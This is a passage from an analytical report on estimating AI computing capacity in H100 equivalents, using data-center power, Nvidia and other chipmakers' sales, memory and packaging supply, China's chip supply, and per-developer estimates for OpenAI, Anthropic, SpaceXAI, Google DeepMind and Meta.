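| GB300 chips, 1,400 W each | 345,000 | 0.87 million |
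| Peak PUE 1.2 | 469,000 | 1.19 million |
| Combined overhead 1.85 | 379,000 | 0.96 million |
| Combined overhead 1.49 | 469,000 | 1.18 million |
| 1,176 MW read as IT power | 563,000 | 1.42 million |
| GB200 speed with sparsity | 402,000 | 2.03 million |

The two alternative overheads come from sources that disagree with Epoch. Lockwood rates a GB200 rack at 140 kW instead of the 132 kW implied by Epoch's ratio, which gives an overhead of 1.85. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* lists that chip's power as 1,400 W and its "all-in" power as about 2,090 W, which gives 1.49. The all-in figure includes a share of the cooling, yet it is lower than the 2,440 W that Epoch's method would give for IT power alone. SemiAnalysis may be estimating what a server typically draws, and Epoch the most it could draw. The maximum is the safer choice for estimating how many chips fit within a site's capacity,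 because an operator has to be able to supply it.

Reasonable choices of PUE and overhead each change the result by less than 20%, but the choice of chip can change it far more. Abilene's 840 MW of IT power would give 400,000 H100e at Horinger's rate per megawatt, and 4.3 million at the rate Epoch projects for the fifth building at Omaha. No operator can choose from that whole range in a given year, but a forecaster looking two or three years ahead faces much of it. Any error in the power estimate adds a proportional error, so if the site's IT power could be 1.4 times higher or lower, its H100e could be too.

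As the GB300 row shows, a site full of GB300s has fewer H100e than a site with the same power supply full of GB200s, even though the GB300 is newer and Nvidia sells it as an improvement. The two have the same 8-bit speed, but the GB300 draws more power. The extra power goes mainly to more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, neither of which H100e measures.

### What H100e leaves out

*Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) uses four quantities to model how fast hardware can run a language model: arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory), memory capacity, and the delay when chips wait for one another. H100e covers only arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts compute in H100e but warns that FLOP/s alone are not enough.

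The omission matters less for training than for inference. During training, a chip processes many pieces of text together and can use each parameter it reads from memory for many calculations, so arithmetic speed is often close to being the real limit. During inference, a model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. For each token, the chips must read a large part of the model from memory, and they may do little arithmetic with it unless they are serving many users at once.

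Nvidia's H200 shows the effect of memory almost in isolation. As Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* explains, the H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed as the H100, but more and faster memory. It can produce up to 1.9 times as many tokens a second with Meta's Llama 70B, yet both chips count as one H100e. The extra memory also lets a server hold larger models. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 GB with 16-bit numbers, which fits on one server with eight H200s. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, so the operator has to compress the model or split it between servers.

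Number formats cause errors in training estimates as well. H100e counts 8-bit integer and floating-point performance equally, but frontier training uses floating-point numbers. Huawei's 910-series chips and Google's TPUs before v7 are fast with 8-bit integers but have no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. A developer training on them would normally use 16-bit numbers, at half the speed that H100e implies. Horinger's 81,000 H100e may therefore be closer to 40,000 for training. The Ascend 950 supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the projected fall in capacity per megawatt at Horinger is partly an artifact of measuring in H100e.

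Software further complicates the comparison with China. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. One H100e of Huawei chips probably delivers less useful training than one H100e of Nvidia chips, though none of these sources gives a reliable number for the difference.

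The effect of the links between chips is the hardest part to quantify because it depends on the job. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a table of results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, lists about 8,700 tokens a second for each GB300 in a 72-GPU rack running the model DeepSeek R1, and about 8,800 for each closely related B300 in an ordinary eight-GPU server. The rack's much larger network of fast links gave no advantage on that test. Yet SemiAnalysis measured gains of up to 55 times for GB200 racks over H100s, although the GB200 has only 2.5 times the peak speed. The 55-fold gain applies to the conditions that favor the rack most.

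The kind of work explains some of the difference. SemiAnalysis contrasts tests that use single requests of fixed length with the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. An agent keeps returning to the same long text, made up of its instructions, the files it has read, and what it has done so far. To avoid processing this text again at each step, the system stores intermediate results in a cache, which takes a lot of memory and often has to move between chips. Memory and the links between chips therefore matter much more for agents than for short questions.

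Memory bandwidth is an alternative measure of computing capacity. Epoch tracks the total bandwidth of the memory shipped with AI chips, which has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. But *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this count leaves out chips with a different design. Groq's LPU would count as zero because it has none of the separate high-bandwidth memory that GPUs use. It keeps its data on the chip itself, where it can move 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times as much as a B200.

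### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index takes into account memory and the communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the workload behind the index. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache, and the system processes about 1,000 new tokens. This workload is memory-intensive, and the newest chips do very well on it. The index counts one GB300 as eight H200s, although the GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H200's.

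The index gives a higher estimate of growth than peak speed does. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) applies it to Epoch's chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the agent-work capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their total peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. The average H100e in the stock therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for this kind of inference within a year.

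Nearly all of that improvement came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* attributes to Blackwell 73% of the world's capacity for agent inference by mid-2026, but 50% of the peak speed. Per H100e, Blackwell chips therefore provide about 2.7 times as much agent inference capacity as the other chips. A company that bought early and still runs mostly H100s would look considerably weaker under the index than in a table of H100e.

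The index is calculated from hardware specifications and doesn't account for software quality or how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch compared it with real results for the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by half, comparisons between chips are unaffected. The worst case for the headline result is that only Blackwell chips fall short. Halving only their contribution would reduce the growth to no less than 2.9 times, which is still above 2.6 but by a much smaller margin.

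Chips differ even more in measured results than in the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays the work of real coding agents on a system and measures how many agents the system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s in this test. The index implies an advantage of about four times, after allowing for the GB300's higher power. The GB300 provides only about 26% more H100e per megawatt than the H200.

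According to Forkast, the GB300 system served 91,507 agents per megawatt and a system with eight AMD MI355X chips served 3,551. The two chips have almost the same peak 8-bit speed and rated power, so they would count as equal in H100e. The result probably exaggerates AMD's disadvantage, because Artificial Analysis built the AMD system itself, whereas chip makers can tune the systems they submit. Even so, a 26-to-1 difference is very large.

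Multiplying every future H100e figure by 1.8 a year to correct for this would be a mistake. Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the whole stock grew 4.6-fold. With the next generation of chips, H100e may also start to overstate the growth in inference capacity. Nvidia's VR200, from the Rubin generation, scores about 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index. When Nvidia announced the Rubin racks in 2025, it claimed about 3.3 times the 8-bit training speed of a GB300 rack. If the finished product matches that claim, its H100e will rise faster than its capacity to serve agents.

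H100e remains the better of the two units for estimating how large a training run a site could support, provided the number format and the maker of the chips are stated with it. The index suits questions about how many users or agents a company can serve. These uses overlap because developers now do part of their training by having a model make many long attempts at a problem, which is inference, and rewarding the good ones.

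## Counting chips from sales and supply

A site count misses buildings that nobody has found, so analysts start from chip makers' sales to estimate the world total. This method works best for Nvidia, which reports its revenue every quarter. The other makers disclose less, so analysts need a different workaround for each.

### One Nvidia quarter

Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute (mainly chips and servers) and networking (cables and switches). Epoch AI starts with the compute revenue and subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's earnings commentary, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

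For the three months to October 26, 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported data-center revenue of $51.2 billion. A simplified version of the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute made up 84% of data-center revenue over the first nine months of that fiscal year, which gives about $43.0 billion for the quarter.
2. Taking off 3% for software and cloud services leaves $41.7 billion of hardware.
3. The B300 had reached two-thirds of sales within Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the B200 made up most of the rest. Assume that the older H100 and H200 still brought in 5% of hardware revenue.
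4. Divide each chip's revenue by the geometric mean of Epoch's price range.

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300 | $26.4 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 612,000 | 1.55 million |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 355,000 | 0.90 million |
| H100 and H200 | $2.1 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 81,000 | 0.08 million |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million | 2.5 million |

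Doubling the assumed 5% to 10% lowers the total in H100e by only about 2%. Prices matter more, since the quarter's sales come to 0.92 million chips if every price is at the top of its range and 1.19 million if every price is at the bottom.

Another easy mistake is to use the price of a whole rack. Analysts' estimates for a rack of 72 GB200 chips range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but some of that money counts as networking revenue and some goes to the companies that assemble the servers. Dividing Nvidia's compute revenue by $49,000 instead of $37,200 would undercount B200s by 24%.

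Nvidia has provided one direct check. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Hopper match is weaker evidence of the method's accuracy, because the price estimates for 2024 and 2025 already took Huang's disclosure into account. The Blackwell result, which is about 15% too low, is a better guide. When the figures are converted to H100e, the two errors partly cancel, and the model's total for both generations is about 7% below Nvidia's.

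### What replaces revenue for the other makers

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives have put custom processors at roughly 65% of that. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the resulting $13 billion to Google. No public price exists, so it estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

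Price = manufacturing cost / (1 − gross margin)

Epoch considers margins of 50% to 65% plausible, so a TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for between $10,000 and $14,300. Epoch's median price estimate is $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, at which the same spending would buy 50% more v7s than at Epoch's median. The estimated split between TPU generations is another weak point because it relies heavily on conversations with experts.

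The count has been most clearly wrong for Amazon. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, largely from the size of Amazon's data centers, that the company had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon stated that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch's figures for the two big campuses that serve Anthropic add up to about a million chips, which is well within Amazon's total, so most of the error probably came from guessing how many chips Amazon had elsewhere. Epoch now relies mainly on Amazon's own number, with an uncertainty of perhaps 10%, and much less on estimates from data centers.

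AMD reports revenue from AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors. It disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for 2025 Epoch has to guess their share quarter by quarter. Its estimate for the second quarter ranges from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The main new chip, the MI325X, could have cost between $10,000 and $20,000. If all the revenue had come from that chip, AMD could have sold as few as 40,000 or as many as 130,000. AMD is small enough that this uncertainty has little effect on the world total.

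Huawei has no usable revenue figure, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' chip counts. It estimates that Huawei's 2025 total was about 200,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 600,000 of the newer 910C, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow. The investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each chip, or only about 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000 chips, though it may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Epoch prefers SemiAnalysis' higher count because it is far more detailed. That is a fair reason to base the central estimate on it, but it doesn't justify excluding Bernstein's figure from the interval.

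Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, is one of the smallest companies but the best documented, because it publishes unit sales in its annual report. After subtracting the company's cheap chips for small devices, Epoch estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, each equal to 0.26 H100e.

Epoch leaves out chips designed by Microsoft, Meta, Intel, and startups such as Cerebras. It believes these make up less than 10% of the world's stock.

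### The total, and what to subtract from it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It was released on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), but its Nvidia data ended in October 2025. Including sales through the end of 2025 raises the total to about 20 million H100e, more than half of which was sold that year.

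*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* puts growth in peak 8-bit speed at 2.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025. At that rate of growth, the total would be about 31 million by mid-2026.

Sales have since accelerated. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026. If each dollar bought as much computing capacity as it did a year earlier, Nvidia sold about 5.3 million H100e that quarter. In that case, the world total had probably passed 36 million H100e by late October, even without other makers' sales since the summer.

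Not all of these chips are in use. Some have worn out, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract them. This has little effect on the total because most of the stock is new. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 and that 2.7 times as much capacity was added that year as in 2024. Chips sold before 2024 therefore made up only about 9% of the stock at the end of 2025. Even if all of them had worn out, the total would have fallen only from 20 million to a little over 18 million. Worn-out chips could matter more if sales stopped growing, because chips from the peak years would then wear out without a larger number of new ones to replace them.

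Chips that haven't started working yet are a much larger deduction. The usual method is to take the number sold at an earlier date as the number working now:

Working stock today = chips sold up to (today − deployment lag)

If chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, the working stock at the end of 2025 was 16 million H100e, and 20% of all the AI computing capacity ever sold was still in transit, in storage or being installed. If they take two quarters, the working stock was 12 million H100e and the share not yet in use was 40%. If sales grew evenly through the first half of 2026, the working stock in the middle of the year was about 25 million H100e with the one-quarter lag and 20 million with the two-quarter lag.

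There is little evidence on how long the lag is. Epoch AI uses one quarter in its site database, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's sales and OpenAI's use of the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's largest customers got its newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. That favors the shorter lag, but it's Nvidia's own claim about its most capable customers, and the month may be counted from delivery rather than sale.

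Smuggling changes each country's share of the world total but not the total itself, since Nvidia has already recorded the sale of a chip that is later smuggled. ChinaTalk estimated China's computing capacity at about 2.8 million H100e by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely. A colleague's separate estimate, based on demand for AI services, was nearly the same.

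The agreement between the demand-side and supply-side estimates is limited evidence for either, because both are very uncertain, as their authors acknowledge. The demand-side estimate, as ChinaTalk explains, starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e needed for all Chinese AI work and assumes that this is 20% of the installed chips. The author considers any share from 10 to 30% possible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The supply-side estimate is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Its total also includes chips in other countries, so adding it to a count of chips in Malaysia or the United States would count some of them twice.

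### Comparing the sales count with the sites

Epoch AI estimates that the sites it has located held 46% of the world's working AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Across that interval, the world's total ranges from about 1.3 times to more than three times the capacity at those sites.

The interval is so wide because coverage is the capacity of the sites in the database divided by the world total, and both are uncertain. The capacity of the sites depends on estimates of their power and guesses about their chips. Errors at individual sites tend to cancel across a large database, but an error in a shared assumption, such as which chips Google was installing in a given year, does not. The world total depends on the sales estimates and the deployment lag. At the growth rates of early 2026, lengthening the lag from one quarter to two would by itself raise coverage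 from 46% to about 57%.

An edition of the Epoch AI site table from around June 2026 allows the same comparison. Adding up the latest figure for each site gives about 3.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 23% of the 16 million then working worldwide. For the end of June 2026, the same sites total about 8.8 million, some of it projected, or 35% of 25 million. Coverage rises partly because Epoch adds sites, but also because so much new capacity goes into the very large campuses it already tracks.

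Epoch AI mostly limits the database to data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it leaves out many chips in older buildings. It also misses chips in sites too small to attract attention. A company's size doesn't indicate whether its chips are missing, because the five largest hyperscalers, which owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI, also have many older and smaller buildings.

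Repeating this sum risks double counting. The Epoch AI table contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", with the same seven dates and capacities as Google Omaha. It is presumably a test copy that a staff member forgot to remove. Including it would add 65,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and 140,000 in mid-2026. That's less than 2% of the total, but a program that ranks sites or counts Google's buildings would treat it as a real data center. Adding up every row would cause a much larger error, because each site has a separate row for each date and most of its chips appear in several rows.

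A count can also include the same chips twice, once under the company that operates them and again under the company that rents them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by leaving tenants out of the operators' totals. It also separates deployed chips from those being installed or only announced.

Comparing an estimate of computing capacity with total world chip sales is a quick way to catch overestimates. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a Croatian article, reports that ten countries have a combined capacity equivalent to 79 million H100s, citing Epoch's data. That is about four times the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The most likely explanation is that the figure includes planned sites, some of which may never open.

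### Memory, packaging and wafers

The same supply chain also limits how many chips can arrive in the next few years. A modern AI chip consists of one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. TSMC in Taiwan prints Nvidia's logic dies on silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. Advanced packaging then connects the dies and memory through thousands of tiny wires. A Blackwell chip has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so a million chips require two million good dies, eight million stacks and a million successful packages. A shortage of any one of these limits the number of finished chips.

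Memory appears to be the component in shortest supply in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and that Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. In November, Nvidia also announced new agreements for packaging and for substrates, the boards that packaged chips sit on. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that demand still exceeded supply and that Nvidia might pay suppliers in advance to help them expand.

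These contracts allow a rough forecast of Nvidia's sales. About $203 billion of the commitments fall due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2028, which runs from early 2027 to early 2028. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73% that year, so production costs would be a little over a quarter of revenue. If the $203 billion covered all of those costs, it would support sales of around $740 billion, or 1.6 times the annualized sales of the October 2026 quarter. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by 75% over the fiscal year, up from an earlier forecast of 70%, and cites additional manufacturing capacity as one reason.

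However, revenue can grow faster than the number of chips if prices rise. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders and plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028. If revenue grows by 75% and the average price of equivalent chips by 10%, the number of chips grows by only 59%. An analyst who kept using the 2025 prices in the table above would count revenue from higher prices as new computing capacity.

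Analysts can also start the count from memory supply instead of revenue. In an analysis of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips that year, compared with 4.5 million sold in 2025. Those 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, but this measure also accounts for the bit length of the numbers the chips process, so the figure shouldn't be added directly to the sales totals above.

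The memory model's estimate of 5.9 million chips looks low compared with Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $177 billion in the two quarters to October 2026, excluding $20 billion from Vera Rubin. If prices and compute's share of revenue were the same as in late 2025, that would be about 3.6 million chips, not counting Rubin chips or the other two quarters. A sharp rise in the average price or in networking's share of revenue could explain part of the difference. But Nvidia says it has kept to the prices it had already agreed, so the memory model probably underestimates Nvidia's output.

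At least one forecast based on wafers and packaging has proved accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis put 2024 production at about a quarter of the 2025 level, which brings the total to roughly 1.4 million, the number Amazon disclosed a year later. The estimate from Amazon's data centers was almost twice as high, though it used far more recent evidence. One case doesn't show that packaging forecasts are generally more accurate, but packaging allocations cover all of a company's chips, wherever they end up.

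Packaging capacity is hard to express as a number of chips because the packages keep growing. TSMC plans to expand its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A factory could therefore produce fewer packages and still deliver more computing capacity.

The bottleneck may also move. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, names logic, memory and power. He expects the worst constraint by 2030 to be ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines TSMC needs for its most advanced wafers. Chip makers can stretch scarce memory by putting less of it in each chip, as Nvidia is doing with its 2027 flagship, according to Epoch AI. Such a chip counts for as many H100e as before, although it would be worse at work that needs a lot of memory.

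### China's supply

American export controls limit both which finished chips China can import and its access to the components and machines it needs to make its own. Chips designed for China brought in around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while they were legal. Nvidia lost permission to sell the last of them, the H20, in April 2025. It later received a license to sell the H200 there, but its November 2026 forecast, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), includes no data-center compute revenue from China.

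That leaves Huawei as the main domestic supplier, and its output depends on where it gets its memory. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
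| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. It amounts to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce.

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on what it can smuggle and on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

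That expansion would make memory much less of a handicap, but by then Huawei's weaker chips would matter more. Epoch breaks the gap in output between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage in compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

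In 2028 Huawei would then produce about a million H100e, or 1% of Nvidia's output. This is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because it excludes smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips a year like the 950PR, it would add about 375,000 H100e. Smuggling would have to be enormous to narrow the gap with Nvidia much. Ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic supply would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

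Chinese companies can use more chips than Chinese chipmakers supply. Huawei and Cambricon together sold about 745,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025. If ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is roughly right, they supplied about a quarter of it, and most of the rest is foreign chips that Chinese companies imported, smuggled or use remotely. Remote use is the hardest to count because the chips can be in another country's data center under another company's name.

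## Working out which developer can use the chips

Sales records show who bought a chip, but a different company often uses it. Five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own most of the world's AI compute. They rent some of it to other companies, train and run their own models on some, and use the rest to improve products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI can't tell which of these uses takes the most compute.

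OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added several other suppliers. Anthropic is one of the largest users of chips, but it would barely appear in a table of chip owners. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, citing the company's prospectus, puts its compute and infrastructure bill for the same six months at $8.95 billion.

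Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centers, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But partners will supply the land, power and operations, and Anthropic will lease the capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. So outsiders may still find those chips under another company's name.

Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately from ownership. It credits a chip to a developer if the developer can run research, training or inference on it, even when the chip is idle. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers five American developers, which Epoch believes had the most compute in 2025 and 2026.

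### OpenAI, from gigawatts to chips

OpenAI disclosed year-end capacities of 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. To convert these figures, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its chips for years, because it mostly rents on long contracts, and that the chips it adds each year resemble what Nvidia was selling shortly before. A Hopper chip (an H100 or H200) takes about 1,454 W of IT power. A GB200 takes about 2,090 W and counts as 2.53 H100e. A simplified version of the calculation, which reads OpenAI's figures as IT power, is:

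1. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's 200 MW held a mix of H100s and older chips. Epoch puts this at 103,000 H100e.
2. In 2024 OpenAI added 400 MW. If it was all Hopper, that is 275,000 chips, for a total of 378,000 H100e.
3. In 2025 OpenAI added 1,300 MW. If two-thirds of that power went to Blackwell, it ran 415,000 GPUs, or 1.05 million H100e. The other third ran 298,000 Hoppers.
4. The total at the end of 2025 is 1.73 million H100e.

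Epoch's full model gives 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. The close match for 2025 is expected because the assumption that two-thirds of the new power went to Blackwell roughly reproduces Epoch's estimate of about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell in OpenAI's fleet. The total would be 1.61 million if half the new power went to Blackwell and 1.95 million if all of it did. OpenAI may have received new chips earlier than the average buyer, which would favor a higher figure, but overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early 2025.

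OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold over the two years and its computing capacity about 17-fold. The starting figure of 0.2 GW is the least certain part of that growth rate, because OpenAI appears to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW. The true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, whereas the same rounding changes the 2025 figure by less than 3%.

### Checking OpenAI's total against its cloud bill

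OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 bill by a price per chip-hour would give the average capacity over the year, which is too low for December because OpenAI was growing so fast. If spending grew steadily at 2.4 times a year, it had reached an annual rate of about $24.4 billion by the end of 2025. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so at $1.70 per H100e-hour:

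$24.4 billion / (8,760 × $1.70) = 1.64 million H100e

This is also the median of Epoch's own spending model, and $1.70 per H100e-hour is the price that reproduces it. The result is quite sensitive to the price. At $1.30 OpenAI could have rented 2.1 million H100e, and at $2.00 only 1.4 million. SemiAnalysis' survey of three-year rentals in August 2025 implies a price of $1.30 to $1.60.

The check still helps determine whether OpenAI's 1.9 GW was IT power or facility power. If it was facility power, the total would be lower and OpenAI would have been paying roughly $2.70 per H100e-hour, far above the survey prices. That supports Epoch's view that OpenAI meant IT power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, so the near-match a year later was probably partly luck.

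Neither method covers the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers. Epoch's high estimate is that these are equivalent to 25% of OpenAI's fleet, or about 435,000 H100e. Leaving them out is reasonable, because OpenAI probably can't move them to research and has received no share of the revenue from them since April 2026. Epoch does include the chips that serve Anthropic's models through other companies' clouds, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025, because Anthropic pays for them. A count of every chip running each company's models would therefore show a larger lead for OpenAI than the published figures do.

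Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that its compute spending will reach $50 billion in 2026, about three times the 2025 level. Converting this spending into computing capacity based only on Nvidia's chips will become less accurate as OpenAI uses more chips from other companies. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI will rent 457 MW of AMD chips for six years.

### How the evidence compares

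The next table gives Epoch's estimates for all five developers in H100e. An estimate's grade is strong if the company that runs the chips has disclosed its power or chip counts, fair if outsiders have to infer the total from several partial clues, and weak if the result depends on a guess about how a parent company divides its chips.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence | Grade |
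| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures, checked against spending | Strong |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Chip counts at two known sites | Strong |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's memo, one large campus, spending | Fair |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share | Weak |
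| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share | Weak |

SpaceXAI's chips were the easiest to count at the end of 2025 because it used nearly all of the chips its parent owned. Colossus 1 in Memphis had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together these equal 554,000 H100e. The rest of the estimate allows for rented chips and for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running.

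### Anthropic

The main source for Anthropic's total is an OpenAI memo to its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in understating its rival's capacity. Epoch assumes that about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, at 977. The average is about 865 per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e.

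Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, while the memo credits it with 74% as much power. Epoch suggested that Anthropic's growth might have come late in the year, and the prospectus now supports this. Compute and infrastructure cost only $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves about $4.5 billion for the second half. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) puts the full-year total at $7.3 billion, based on a leaked draft, which would leave $5 billion for the second half. UA.News' figure of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 implies about $3.35 billion for the first quarter.

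Anthropic was therefore probably spending about $12 billion a year at the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's rate. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for 0.8 million H100e. To have 1.19 million, Anthropic would have to pay about a third less per H100e-hour than OpenAI. That is possible, since Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips.

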